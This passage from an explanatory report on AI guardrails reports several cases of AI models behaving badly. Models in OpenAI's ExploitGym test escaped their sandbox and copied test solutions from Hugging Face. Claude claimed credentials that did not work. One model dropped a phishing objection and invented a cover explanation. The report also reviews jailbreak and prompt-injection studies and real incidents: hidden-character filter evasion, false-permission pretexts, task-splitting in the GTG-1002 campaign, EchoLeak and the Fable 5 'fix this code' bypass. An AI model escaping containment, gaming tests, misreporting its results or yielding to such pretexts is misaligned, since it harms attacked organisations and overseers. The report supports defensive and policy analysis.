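A fixed test can still be informative if the prompts are new. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) sent 1,445 prompts to ten publicly available filters from companies including Meta, Google, IBM and Alibaba. His table of sources adds up to 1,545, an error he doesn't explain. Most of the prompts came from public collections, but he wrote 145 for the study, many of which presented a harmful request as academic research or business.

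Alibaba's Qwen3Guard was the most accurate filter overall, at 85.3%. It classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. Every filter did worse on the new prompts. Young suspects that the developers had trained their filters on the public collections. If so, Qwen3Guard's 91.0% partly reflects memorized training data.

The filter may have memorised old attacks, but the new prompts may also have been harder, and the comparison can't separate these explanations. Some of the new prompts were deliberate borderline cases, and others concerned mental-health crises, where blocking the user isn't obviously right. With only 145 new prompts, the margin of error is about eight percentage points, which is small compared with the 57-point drop.

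IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 lost only 6.5 points, so a large drop isn't inevitable. But a small drop doesn't mean a filter is good, since a filter that caught few attacks of either kind would also have a small drop. Granite Guardian and a filter from NVIDIA also sometimes wrote the harmful content themselves instead of classifying the request. They could do this because many newer filters are complete language models, which can output more than "allow" or "block".

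### Text the filter cannot read

In *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails*, Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025) tried to make filters and models read the same text differently. They work at Lancaster University and Mindgard, a company that sells AI security testing. They disguised 476 prompt injections and 78 jailbreaks with twelve character-level tricks, such as look-alike letters, upside-down text and invisible characters attached to an emoji.

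Text hidden behind an emoji got past every filter every time. In Help Net Security's *Why security teams cannot rely solely on AI guardrails*, Mindgard's chief executive, Peter Garraghan, explains that a filter's software may discard the hidden characters before the text reaches the classifier. The classifier then checks only the emoji, but the main model may still decode the hidden message.

Averaged over all twelve tricks, 72% of the injections got past Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield, 70% got past Meta's Prompt Guard and 20% got past the second version of Protect AI's detector. The ranking of the last two reversed when the researchers used programs that replace the most influential words with synonyms or misspellings. Of those injections, 2.8% got past Prompt Guard and 68% got past the Protect AI detector.

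The word-replacing programs work best when a filter reports its confidence, which Azure Prompt Shield doesn't do. Hackett and colleagues therefore used Protect AI's filter to find out which words mattered, then attacked Prompt Shield. This raised the average success rate for injections by about six percentage points, from 64%. For jailbreaks, the best of the eight programs got only three more of the 78 prompts past the filter, and one lowered the success rate.

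These figures show how often disguised text gets past the filter. For an attack to succeed, the model behind the filter must also understand the text and act on it. The study relies on language models' general ability to read disguised text. A model may well read look-alike letters but fail on some of the stranger disguises, in which case the damage would be smaller than the figures suggest.

Character tricks should also be easier to fix than most weaknesses, because ordinary software can remove or decode invisible characters before the filter runs. It has no comparable way to handle an email that politely asks the assistant to log a request with the event organiser.

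### Judges of safety and judges of mathematics

Some companies use language models called "AI judges" as automated security gatekeepers. In March 2026, Unit 42's *Auditing the Gatekeepers* warned that a tool called AdvJudge-Zero could find inconspicuous text that made these judges approve policy violations. Infosecurity Magazine reported the warning in *Researchers Discover Major Security Gaps in LLM Guardrails*.

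The academic paper on the tool, *AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025), makes a much narrower claim. The researchers studied judges that mark answers to maths problems, and they state that they did not try to bypass safety filters. Companies use such judges to train other models, and the researchers worried that a model in training would learn to win approval without solving the problem.

The judge sees a question, a submitted answer and the correct answer, and outputs "Yes" or "No". Its verdict depends on one number, the difference between the scores it gives those two words:

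F = z(No) − z(Yes)

The tool collects short strings that the judge model rates as likely text, submits each in place of a wrong answer, and keeps those the judge approves. The researchers tested six general-purpose judges on four sets of problems. In 22 of the 24 combinations, trying every string fooled the judge on more than 90% of the wrong answers, but the median string fooled it on only about 30%. When "Okay" replaced the whole answer, one judge approved it 50% to 87% of the time, depending on the problem set.

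An attacker who wants help with a crime has to keep the request and can't replace it with "Okay", so this result isn't a failure rate for guardrails. When the researchers added the strings to a complete wrong answer, the success rate was 58.1% on the weakest judge, 27.5% on another, and at most 23% on the remaining general-purpose judges they report. A safety filter that gives a one-word verdict could have the same weakness, and researchers should test for it.

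Infosecurity Magazine also quotes the researchers as saying the tool interacts with a model strictly as a user would. But the procedure in the paper reads the model's probabilities for the next word, which most users of a commercial product never see.

Training a judge on the discovered strings does not always protect it against unfamiliar ones. For Omni-Judge, the weakest of the judges, further training cut the success rate of strings like those it had trained on from 99% to zero. But with strings discovered on other families of models, 30% of wrong answers passed before the training and 32% afterwards. A better-balanced selection of training examples reduced this to 10%. For a second judge, Qwen3-30B, even the simpler training cut the success rate of unfamiliar strings from 98% to 0.4%.

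Li, Wu and Liu then repeated their search on the retrained judges, which most developers don't do. They found no strings that worked among 50 candidates for Omni-Judge and 807 for Qwen3-30B. The result for Qwen3-30B is encouraging. The Omni-Judge result is weak evidence that the training helped, because a search on that judge had found no widely effective strings before the training either, and 3,954 new strings from other models still worked against it 12% of the time.

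### The defences of 2026

Developers have continued to publish defences that they describe as robust. SelfGrader, by Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SelfGrader*, asks a language model to grade how malicious a prompt is on a scale from 0 to 9. It doesn't wait for the model to write a digit. It reads the probabilities of all ten and takes their weighted average, so that a model torn between 2 and 8 gives a middling score. It then asks how harmless the prompt is, and combines the two averages:

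score = ½ × malicious + ½ × (9 − harmless)

A prompt that scores 8 for malice and 3 for harmlessness gets a combined score of 7, and SelfGrader blocks it if the threshold is below 7. Scoring both is meant to cancel out a model's tendency to score high or low.

Zhang and colleagues report strong results with few false positives, and their tests include adaptive attacks. They define an attacker who can refine a prompt over several rounds and may have access to the chatbot's internals, but not to the grading model unless the chatbot grades its own prompts. Nasr's standard requires an attacker who knows about the grader and targets it, for example by searching for wording that lowers the grader's score while still conveying the request to the chatbot.

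The paper also proves a limit on how far the score can be from the correct one. That limit includes the grading model's own errors, multiplied by nine when scores are on a ten-point scale. Attackers look for prompts that make those errors large, so the theorem doesn't protect against an attacker who finds one.

*GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that collects jailbreaks and research papers from the web and compares each prompt with them. The system also checks the chatbot's answers. When this second check catches an attack that the first one missed, the system adds the prompt to its collection. The researchers report that it detected 93.9% of jailbreaks aimed at one chatbot, compared with 72.0% for Meta's Llama Guard 4.

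This test doesn't meet the standard because its attacks came from existing collections and methods, and those tuned by a program were tuned against the chatbot, not GuardrailAgent. The chatbots were ChatGLM3-6B, Vicuna-7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which Chang and colleagues chose because their own safeguards were weak. GuardrailAgent caught every example of two famous role-playing prompts, which is to be expected because it stores famous prompts. It caught between 70% and 77% of attacks from PAIR, a method in which a language model keeps rewriting the request.

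GuardrailAgent's ability to learn raises a fair objection to adaptive testing, in which the attacker adapts but the defence does not. When the system started with an empty collection, its detection rate rose from 3% to 80% after about 90 attacks. A live service can also change its filters. But GuardrailAgent learns only from attacks that its second check catches, so an attacker who gets past both checks can use the same method again.

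### What would count as a filter that holds

No experiment can prove that a filter will withstand every attack. A serious attempt to break it can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken", as Nasr and colleagues put it. Any claim that a filter is robust therefore applies only to a specific attacker with a specific budget, and a developer who makes that claim should specify both.

A convincing test would give skilled people and automated searches full knowledge of the filter and enough time to change their methods after failing. It would also run the same attacks on the model without the filter, since the results for GPT-5 Mini show how easily the model's own resistance can be credited to the filter. An attack would count as successful only if the model behind the filter did what the attacker wanted. The developer would also report how much ordinary traffic the filter blocks at the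 same setting, because even partial success like PIGuard's would be no use to a business if the filter also blocked half its legitimate work.

The test also needs enough cases. If attackers failed on all 80 cases in Nasr's benchmark, their true success rate could still be as high as 3.7%, with 95% confidence. To lower that limit to 0.3%, they would have to fail on every one of about 1,000 cases. An agent that handles payments might need an even lower limit, while a filter meant only to deter casual misuse could pass with a much higher one.

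Anthropic's contests for its Constitutional Classifiers come closest to such a test, but outside experts found universal jailbreaks that participants in one contest had not found.

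## Whether bypasses lead to real harm

A bypass does real harm only if the attacker uses the result against somebody and could not easily have done the same harm without it. The participants in Anthropic's contests got a chatbot to answer questions about chemical weapons, but they harmed nobody. Few public cases clearly meet both conditions. In many others, the attacker used a model without guardrails or asked for something that no guardrail would have forbidden.

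### An espionage campaign run through Claude

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected spies using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into computer networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

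The operators got past Claude's refusal training by falsely claiming to work for legitimate security companies and to be testing defences. Their software also split each attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked, and gave these to separate copies of Claude. Each job looked legitimate by itself, as in the mosaic prompts that Glukhov and colleagues had described in 2023. Much the same claim still worked when LayerX's researchers tried it on Claude in April 2026.

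In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours to find a flaw in a target, write code to exploit it and explore the network behind it. A human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work across the campaign. But Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained credentials that didn't work, or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the operators had to check its results.

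Account monitoring eventually caught the campaign because the activity lasted so long. Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them over the next ten days and notified the organisations affected. The layered defences therefore partly worked, but only after the operators had entered several networks and copied data.

Some security professionals doubted this account. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, told Ars Technica that he didn't believe attackers could get the models to do things nobody else could. Others complained that Anthropic had not published technical traces that defenders could look for in their own networks, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers. Anthropic based its 80% to 90% estimate on the pace and volume of requests but did not publish the calculation. The attribution is also less certain than it first sounded. MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue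 of attackers' methods, describes the group as having a "likely China nexus", and Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) calls the campaign only "suspected" state-sponsored.

Even if every detail is right, it is hard to tell how much difference Claude made. The group relied mostly on open-source hacking tools, and a state can hire people who know how to use them. Claude probably let it attack more targets at once with fewer people. The bypass led to real intrusions, but some might have happened anyway.

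### What attackers say to the models

Programming agents keep a record of the user's prompts on the user's computer. Some hackers accidentally exposed theirs online, and Talos, Cisco's threat research group, collected them. Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this*, published in August 2026, reports that most of the time the attacker just claimed to have permission, and the model complied. The researchers found no sophisticated encoding or other elaborate tricks.

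Attackers often claimed to own the target. Others claimed to be taking part in a capture-the-flag contest, in which people hack practice systems, or a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders to report flaws. One saved the claim of permission in the assistant's long-term memory so that it applied to every later conversation.

| Operation | How the operator dealt with guardrails | Result |
|---|---|---|
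| Tool for flooding targets with traffic | Claimed to be testing protection for a home network | The model built the basic tool before it began to object |
| Bulk email | Claimed that the recipients were former users of the operator's website | A working but unreliable system; Gmail began limiting its mail |
| Hephaestus, an automated intrusion toolkit | Divided the work among more than a dozen agents and used neutral wording | Several break-ins, mainly in Southeast Asia |
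| Access to surveillance cameras | Called live websites a capture-the-flag contest | Recordings from the cameras; an attempt to take over a server failed |
| Attacks on Telegram apps | Switched to an uncensored model after a refusal | A database with more than 1,300 users |

The bulk-email case shows that a model may drop an objection on very little evidence. The operator wanted to send messages about an "account update" to tens of millions of addresses. The model objected that the lists included customers of an unrelated shopping company who had never joined the operator's website, and called the plan "phishing-adjacent". When the operator replied that these were the website's own former users, the model withdrew its objection and invented an innocent explanation for why the lists carried other companies' names.

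A developer could require proof of identity before allowing this kind of work, as OpenAI does for its looser cybersecurity limits, but that would also exclude some honest users.

The agents' tools may also have made refusals less likely. In CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* (2026), an interview published on 24 September, Matt Fredrikson discusses the AgentHarm benchmark, in which some models refused a harmful request in text but complied once they had tools. Developers who test only a model's written answers would miss this.

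Refusals sometimes held. One model declined to attack a company's systems until the user supplied written permission or the address of a bug bounty programme. Another refused to run an exploit against a live website and recognised a form designed to steal employees' passwords. But in other conversations the same operator only had to write "my own server" for the model to start attacking. The model repeatedly raised objections with the operator building the traffic-flooding tool, but by then it had already supplied the basic program.

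Talos concludes that guardrails "did not provide much protection". Its evidence is valuable because it comes from what attackers typed, but it doesn't show how often guardrails fail. Talos doesn't state how many logs it collected or how many requests the models refused. People who gave up after a refusal would leave short logs or none, and careful criminals wouldn't expose theirs. Talos also chose its examples for variety, and it is part of Cisco, which sells security products.

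The results varied with the operator's skill. Novices produced tools that technically worked but they could hardly improve or repair them, while experts built effective systems for breaking into networks. One inexperienced operator had a model try about 1.9 million passwords on a website, without success. Bypasses by novices may do less damage than their number suggests.

### What the developers report

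Anthropic takes nearly the opposite view of how much skill attackers need in its September 2026 report on operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It claims that sophisticated attacks "no longer require sophisticated attackers". Its best example is a French-speaking activist who targeted 42 political parties, media organisations and other bodies and broke into at least 14. Working alone, the activist used Claude to exploit a previously undocumented weakness in the website software WordPress. The activist also built a search engine for looking up political opponents in tens of millions of leaked and stolen records.

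A year earlier, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) had described a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold ransomware that Claude had helped write. It is much easier to believe that an attacker like this gained an ability from the model.

Other cases in the September report fit the claim less well. One group's methods match those of a Russian espionage operation that other investigators call Midnight Blizzard. Another group included two Chinese computer science students, one of whom had interned at a security company. Anthropic also says it chose the most notable and novel cases, not typical ones. The failures Talos reported and the successes Anthropic reported can therefore both be real, and neither set of cases shows how often beginners succeed.

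None of the hacking operations depended on an entirely new technique. Anthropic argues that AI has changed the economics of hacking, because models do work that used to require a team. Several breaches took only two or three hours. The company defines "uplift" as how much more harm an attacker caused with AI than they would have without it, but it describes uplift mainly through examples and doesn't compare these attackers with similar ones who had no model.

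The report also weakens one argument for account monitoring, that attackers risk losing their accounts. Many attackers now steal other people's API keys, the codes that let a company's software use a model and bill the company for it. The French-speaking activist worked for a month using only stolen keys. Affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment, used one victim's key for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. The victim pays for the computing, and the activity appears under the victim's name. If the developer cancels the key, the attacker can switch to another stolen one.

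Monitoring still catches many people. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reports in *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) that 67.3% of them had used AI to write malware. These figures cover only users Anthropic caught and don't show how many had already harmed someone.

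Anthropic found no malicious hacking with Claude Fable or the Mythos models during the period, and says that safeguards greatly reduce these models' ability to do harmful hacking tasks. The safeguards may well have helped, but attackers also had fewer opportunities, because Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos and released Fable 5 only in June 2026. The company can also report only the misuse it detects.

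Google's reports show attackers learning to get past refusals by giving false pretexts. In an early report, according to Computer Weekly, Google had seen only a "handful" of low-effort attempts to use public jailbreak prompts on its Gemini model. By November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group described attackers who posed as students in capture-the-flag contests or as security researchers. iTnews' *State-sponsored threat actors abuse Gemini AI, Google says* gives the example of a China-linked attacker who obtained help this way and then bypassed the guardrails again by starting later requests with a similar one-sentence claim.

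OpenAI's threat report of October 2025 describes Russian-speaking criminals who asked ChatGPT directly for malware. When it refused, they asked for harmless-looking components and assembled these themselves. The refusals slowed them down and meant they had to know which parts they needed, as Glukhov and colleagues would have predicted. OpenAI concluded that attackers were mainly using its models to speed up old methods.

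A refusal can also limit the harm in an operation it doesn't stop. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking propagandist in the Central African Republic who wanted Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the propagandist attributed claims to anonymous sources instead. VPNCentral's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation and Data Theft* reports that OpenAI's programming agent Codex refused to scan live targets without permission, and that the attacker used it for research and for help with their own servers. This second-hand account is weak evidence, but it fits Talos's logs, in which models refused the more obvious requests and helped with the rest.

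Guardrails make little difference to a lot of propaganda. A French advertising agency used Claude to write or rewrite at least 8,913 political articles for about 70 fake news websites. Rewriting a news story is an ordinary request, as Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out, so a guardrail has little to detect. Most of the articles had almost no real readers. The propagandist in the Central African Republic reached a larger audience because he could broadcast on a radio station.

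### Prompt injection outside the laboratory

The best-known injection flaw in a commercial product is EchoLeak, which researchers at Aim Security found in Microsoft 365 Copilot and made public in June 2025. Copilot answers an employee's questions by searching her email and files. An attacker could send her an email containing instructions for Copilot, worded as if they were meant for her. When she later asked about a related subject, Copilot could retrieve the email together with confidential documents. Copilot then followed the instructions and put confidential text into the web address of an image, and loading the image sent the text to the attacker without her having to click on anything.

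EchoLeak used an email whose wording evaded Microsoft's injection filter, which is a guardrail. The researchers also found a way around ordinary software rules that limited which outside addresses Copilot could contact. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, fixed it on its own servers and said no customers had been affected. EchoLeak shows that a widely used product had a serious weakness, but there is no evidence that an attacker stole anything through it.

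Anthropic reports that in 2026 several attackers used prompt injection to steal API keys from companies that resell access to AI models through LiteLLM, a program that connects software to many models. A Russian-speaking criminal whom Anthropic calls GTG-50020 planted malicious instructions in an AI company's automated testing system, which then disclosed its keys for several developers' models. The criminal used the keys to continue attacking that company and others.

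GTG-50020 then repeated the attack, with small changes, against about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. Anthropic doesn't say how many of these attacks succeeded. The attacker wanted access to an unreleased Claude model and never got it. But the stolen keys were a real loss, and the attacker had no right to them before the injection, so the gain from this bypass is much clearer than from most jailbreaks. The company that lost the keys could have limited the damage by keeping its production keys out of a system that processed text from strangers.

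Anthropic could investigate these attacks because the attackers also used Claude. If the attackers had run a model on their own computers, the victims might never have learned how they lost their keys. OWASP's low count of injection incidents may therefore miss some attacks, though this doesn't show that hidden cases are common.

### The sandbox escapes of summer 2026

Some of the most alarming incidents of 2026 are poor evidence about guardrails because the developers had turned the guardrails off. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can exploit 898 real software flaws. Mondaq's *Your AI Vendor's Test Just Broke Containment* (2026) explains that OpenAI had disabled the controls that normally prevent dangerous hacking in order to measure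 the models' full ability.

The models were supposed to stay inside a sandbox, but they found a previously unknown flaw in a service that supplied software packages and used it to reach the internet. They then exploited several flaws at Hugging Face to copy solutions to the test from the company's database.

Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026) describes OpenAI's and Anthropic's models as having broken through "safeguards known as a 'sandbox'". Refusal training and filters, which a reader could easily take "safeguards" to mean, weren't operating in the Hugging Face case, so the escape isn't evidence of whether they would have worked. Fredrikson explains in the CyberScoop interview that the recent escapes happened in tests of hacking ability with guardrails off, not in safety tests.

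Some of that summer's incidents resulted from setup mistakes rather than an escape. OpenAI describes a test that the security company Irregular ran in an environment mistakenly left connected to the internet. The model attacked a real website, apparently taking it for part of the simulation. According to IBM's *AI hacking tests exposed an enterprise security problem*, a Meta model also attacked an outside service because of a configuration mistake.

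These incidents are more relevant to the view that security should come from outside the model. A sandbox is that kind of control, and sandboxes failed because of a software flaw in one case and human error in others. Clever wording doesn't get past ordinary software, but people still have to build and configure it correctly. James Mickens, a Harvard computer scientist, told the Harvard Gazette that when his group worked on stronger sandboxes in 2025, some people dismissed the danger as science fiction.

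According to IBM, Anthropic found that its latest model stopped pursuing its target in a hacking test once it recognised that it had reached the real internet. This suggests that training can restrain a model even during such a test, though a developer would need many more cases before relying on it.

Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that guardrails hindered Hugging Face's staff when they tried to analyse the break-in with American commercial models. The staff instead used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

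### What attackers could have done anyway

Attackers can switch models too. The operator in Talos's logs who targeted Telegram apps spent a long time trying to get past a guarded model's refusals, then moved to an uncensored model that worked quickly. The refusals delayed the operator, but the victims still lost their data. Anyone can also remove the refusals from an open-weight model.

In *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, Schneier (2026) argues that nothing in the Hugging Face incident was exclusive to OpenAI's or Anthropic's best models. He notes that an agent's behaviour also depends on its "harness", the software that controls what the model receives and what happens to its output. If a good harness lets a weaker model do the same work, guarding the strongest models will prevent less harm.

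However, Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that the hackers in Talos's logs mostly used closed models. They may have found closed models better than open ones, in which case effective guardrails would have deprived them of a useful tool. Or the guardrails may have been so easy to bypass that the hackers had no reason to switch. Talos collected records from programs such as Claude Code and Codex, so its sample probably overstates the use of closed models.

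A French-speaking operator used AI to turn published research about a software flaw into a system for stealing passwords and keys, and Talos found data from 54 targets. The operator could have read the research without AI, but building the system would then have taken more time or skill. No conversations from this case survive, so nobody can tell whether any request triggered a guardrail.

Statistics on breaches don't separate these possibilities. IBM found in its 2026 survey that one in four malicious breaches involved AI, a 56% increase on the previous year, and that these cost about $1 million more than the average breach. But attackers can use AI without bypassing a guardrail, and they may use it more often against large companies, whose breaches tend to cost more anyway.

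Answering this question requires a randomised trial, in which chance decides who can use a model. Hong and colleagues published one in February 2026. They had 153 novices work in a real laboratory on a series of biology tasks chosen to resemble the steps of producing a virus. Some could use the internet and mid-2025 language models, and the others could use only the internet.

The main measure was whether participants completed the core sequence of tasks, and the models made no significant difference to it. Of the participants with models, 5.2% completed the sequence, compared with 6.6% of those without. Those with models did somewhat better on most individual tasks. In cell culture, for example, 69% succeeded, compared with 55% of those without, though chance could explain the gap.

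If a model's advice doesn't help novices in the laboratory, they gain little by getting past its guardrails. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that practical work is a bigger obstacle than getting information. It also suggests that the danger from novices may be much smaller than a high score for harmful answers, such as Cisco's 88%, would imply.

However, the trial can't rule out a meaningful effect, because only nine people completed the core sequence. By a rough calculation, the result is compatible with anything from a disadvantage of nine percentage points to an advantage of six for the group with models. Since 6.6% of people succeeded without a model, a six-point advantage would nearly double the success rate. The results also don't show whether models would help trained biologists, who might need help with only one difficult step.

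The trial also can't show what a novice could do with a model from late 2026. Developers have released much more capable models since then, and one that could diagnose a failed experiment might help where the older models didn't. In an Associated Press story carried by WDBO, Anthropic said it had blocked research that could have led to biological weapons and had added stronger safeguards to its latest models. Blocked attempts show that the demand exists, but measuring how much those users would have gained would require a new trial with current models.

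## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US government restricted Claude Fable 5, a commercial AI model, because someone had bypassed its guardrails. Most of the security experts who argued about the decision already accepted that people can bypass any model's guardrails. They disagreed about how dangerous this bypass was and how dangerous a bypass has to be before a company should withdraw its product.

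### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer guardrails. Anthropic limited Mythos 5 to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for letting selected organisations look for flaws in their own software. It offered Fable 5 to the general public, so it added filters meant to block help with cyberattacks. Anthropic says it doubled the staff working on these safeguards in the month before launch. It also says its own staff and outside testers, including the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute, attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak.

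By Thursday, researchers at Amazon had found a narrower way through the guardrails. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), at least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

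According to an Anthropic source, the government told the company at 1 p.m. on Friday to take both models down within 90 minutes. Just after 5 p.m. the Commerce Department sent a letter imposing export controls, which required Anthropic to get government approval before letting any foreign national use either model. The rule covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for all customers.

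The government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new filter.

### "Fix this code"

Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, a company that helps organisations deal with reported software flaws, gave the fullest public account of the bypass. Anthropic had privately sent her the researchers' paper for her opinion. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers gave Fable 5, Mythos and Claude Opus open-source code with publicly known flaws, and new code with flaws they had planted, and asked for a security review. Fable 5 refused, but it complied when they asked the models to "fix this code". The researchers then turned the output, in several manual steps, into scripts that test whether the repairs work.

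Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, said in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) that Fable 5's ability to write proofs of concept appeared to be what had alarmed the White House. A proof of concept is an input that demonstrates an attack by breaking an unrepaired program. Programmers typically use the same input to test a repair, by checking that it no longer breaks the program.

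In its first statement, on 12 June, Anthropic wrote that it had seen the technique identify a small number of minor, previously known vulnerabilities. On 30 June it added that in one case the model had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw.

Moussouris denied that this was a guardrail bypass, since the researchers asked for ordinary defensive work and got it. Willison (2026) agreed, arguing that security flaws are the most important bugs for a coding model to fix. However, Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, treated the incident as a plain failure of the restriction.

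Both descriptions fit the facts. Fable 5 refused to look for flaws but found them when the researchers reworded the request, which makes this a jailbreak in the usual sense. But Anthropic had never meant to stop the model from repairing code. The company says the technique only got past its filters for requests within its safety margin, which are probably harmless but blocked as a precaution.

The exploit code fits that explanation less well. After the model's return, Anthropic published a list of what Fable 5's filters should block, and the list includes exploit development. Even a simple demonstration seems closer to exploit development than to routine repair.

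### Why the request is hard to block

Suppose a volunteer maintains an open-source program that online shops use to take payments. She gives Fable 5 a file from the program and asks it to fix the code. A thief can download the same file and send the same request. As with Vassilev's question about banks' encryption, a filter can't distinguish the two users by their words. The model has to find a flaw to repair it, so its answer shows both of them where the flaw was. The volunteer publishes the repair, and the thief attacks shops that haven't installed it.

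A company can't simply refuse requests about code, since many customers pay for a model mainly to write and repair software. Anthropic therefore divides requests about cybersecurity into four categories:

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's filters are meant to do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, stealing data | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a network by attacking it, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models can't | Block until Anthropic can limit access to people it knows to be legitimate |
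| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a safety margin |
| Benign | Debugging, secure coding, fixing simple or known flaws | Allow |

Under this scheme, the risk posed by a model finding a flaw depends on whether other widely available models could find it too. A filter can't determine that from the request, because "Fix this code" could refer to a file with a beginner's mistake or one with a flaw that experts have missed for years. A filter that checks the answer has more information, but it would have to judge how hard the flaw was to find, and its judgement would go out of date whenever a competitor released a better model.

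A developer could instead have the model ask what the work is for. LayerX's test in April, before Fable 5's release, showed that this approach is weak, because Claude attacked a network once the researchers claimed to be testing its defences. LayerX's chief executive, Or Eshed, told the New York Times, in the article The Indian Express republished, that he expected a large number of attacks to force AI companies to rethink their security. His company sells security products, so he has a commercial reason to predict this.

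With Fable 5, Anthropic stopped relying on users' claims that they had permission. The model's filters are meant to refuse this kind of network testing whoever asks, which also blocks professional testers. Checking customers' identities would let some of them use the model for this work. Identity checks would help less with requests like "fix this code", because a company can hardly demand credentials from every programmer who wants a bug fixed.

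### The government's case

The Commerce Department's letter gave no specific details of the threat, according to Anthropic. The government's reasons are known mainly from one adviser's post on X and from officials who spoke anonymously.

The adviser was David Sacks, co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarises his argument that a trusted partner had found a way through the guardrails separating Fable 5 from the unrestricted hacking abilities of Mythos. By his account, the government asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to repair the guardrails or withdraw the model, and Amodei declined. Sacks thought any bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon must be serious, and pointed out that Anthropic itself had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon.

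A senior official went further in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, saying that the workaround gave access to the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. Another official told Axios that competitors' models were not a comparable threat because none surpassed the level set by Mythos.

The worry was reasonable in principle. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share a model, so only guardrails keep the public from using abilities that Anthropic had called too dangerous for general release. The Decoder notes that Amodei said in 2023 that a jailbreak "could be life or death", though he was referring to dangerous science, not software. Given such warnings, Anthropic should not have been too surprised that officials took a jailbreak seriously.

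The public evidence doesn't support the claim that the bypass gave access to Mythos's full abilities. Stamos told Axios that only the Mythos models could turn a proof of concept into a fully autonomous attack. He said nobody could give Fable 5 the whole Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and have it find all the security bugs, and that Amazon did not claim otherwise. Moussouris described a few manual experiments on short-listed flaws, not a general-purpose hacking tool.

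Officials may have had other reasons. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* describes a fear that China could copy the model through distillation, which means training another model on its answers. Anthropic told Semafor that the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. If so, the bypass may have settled an existing argument. The administration had also been feuding with Anthropic over the military's use of its models, but Sacks denied any connection.

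The two sides disagree about whether Anthropic refused to act. A White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company had never refused to fix anything and that officials gave no details in their first call. Both accounts could be roughly true if officials demanded that Anthropic pull the model and Anthropic replied that the bypass didn't justify it.

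### The case against the ban

Anthropic argued that the bypass was narrow and exposed nothing attackers couldn't already get. It later reported that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit code. Anthropic has a stake in these results, but anyone who has the Amazon paper could check them.

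Anthropic also argued that a rule allowing recalls over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases, because it suspects that no developer can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. It said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

Stamos organised an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. More than 40 people had signed by the evening of Sunday, 14 June. SC Media later counted 126 signatories, including at least 26 current and former heads of corporate security, and Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) put the total at nearly 150.

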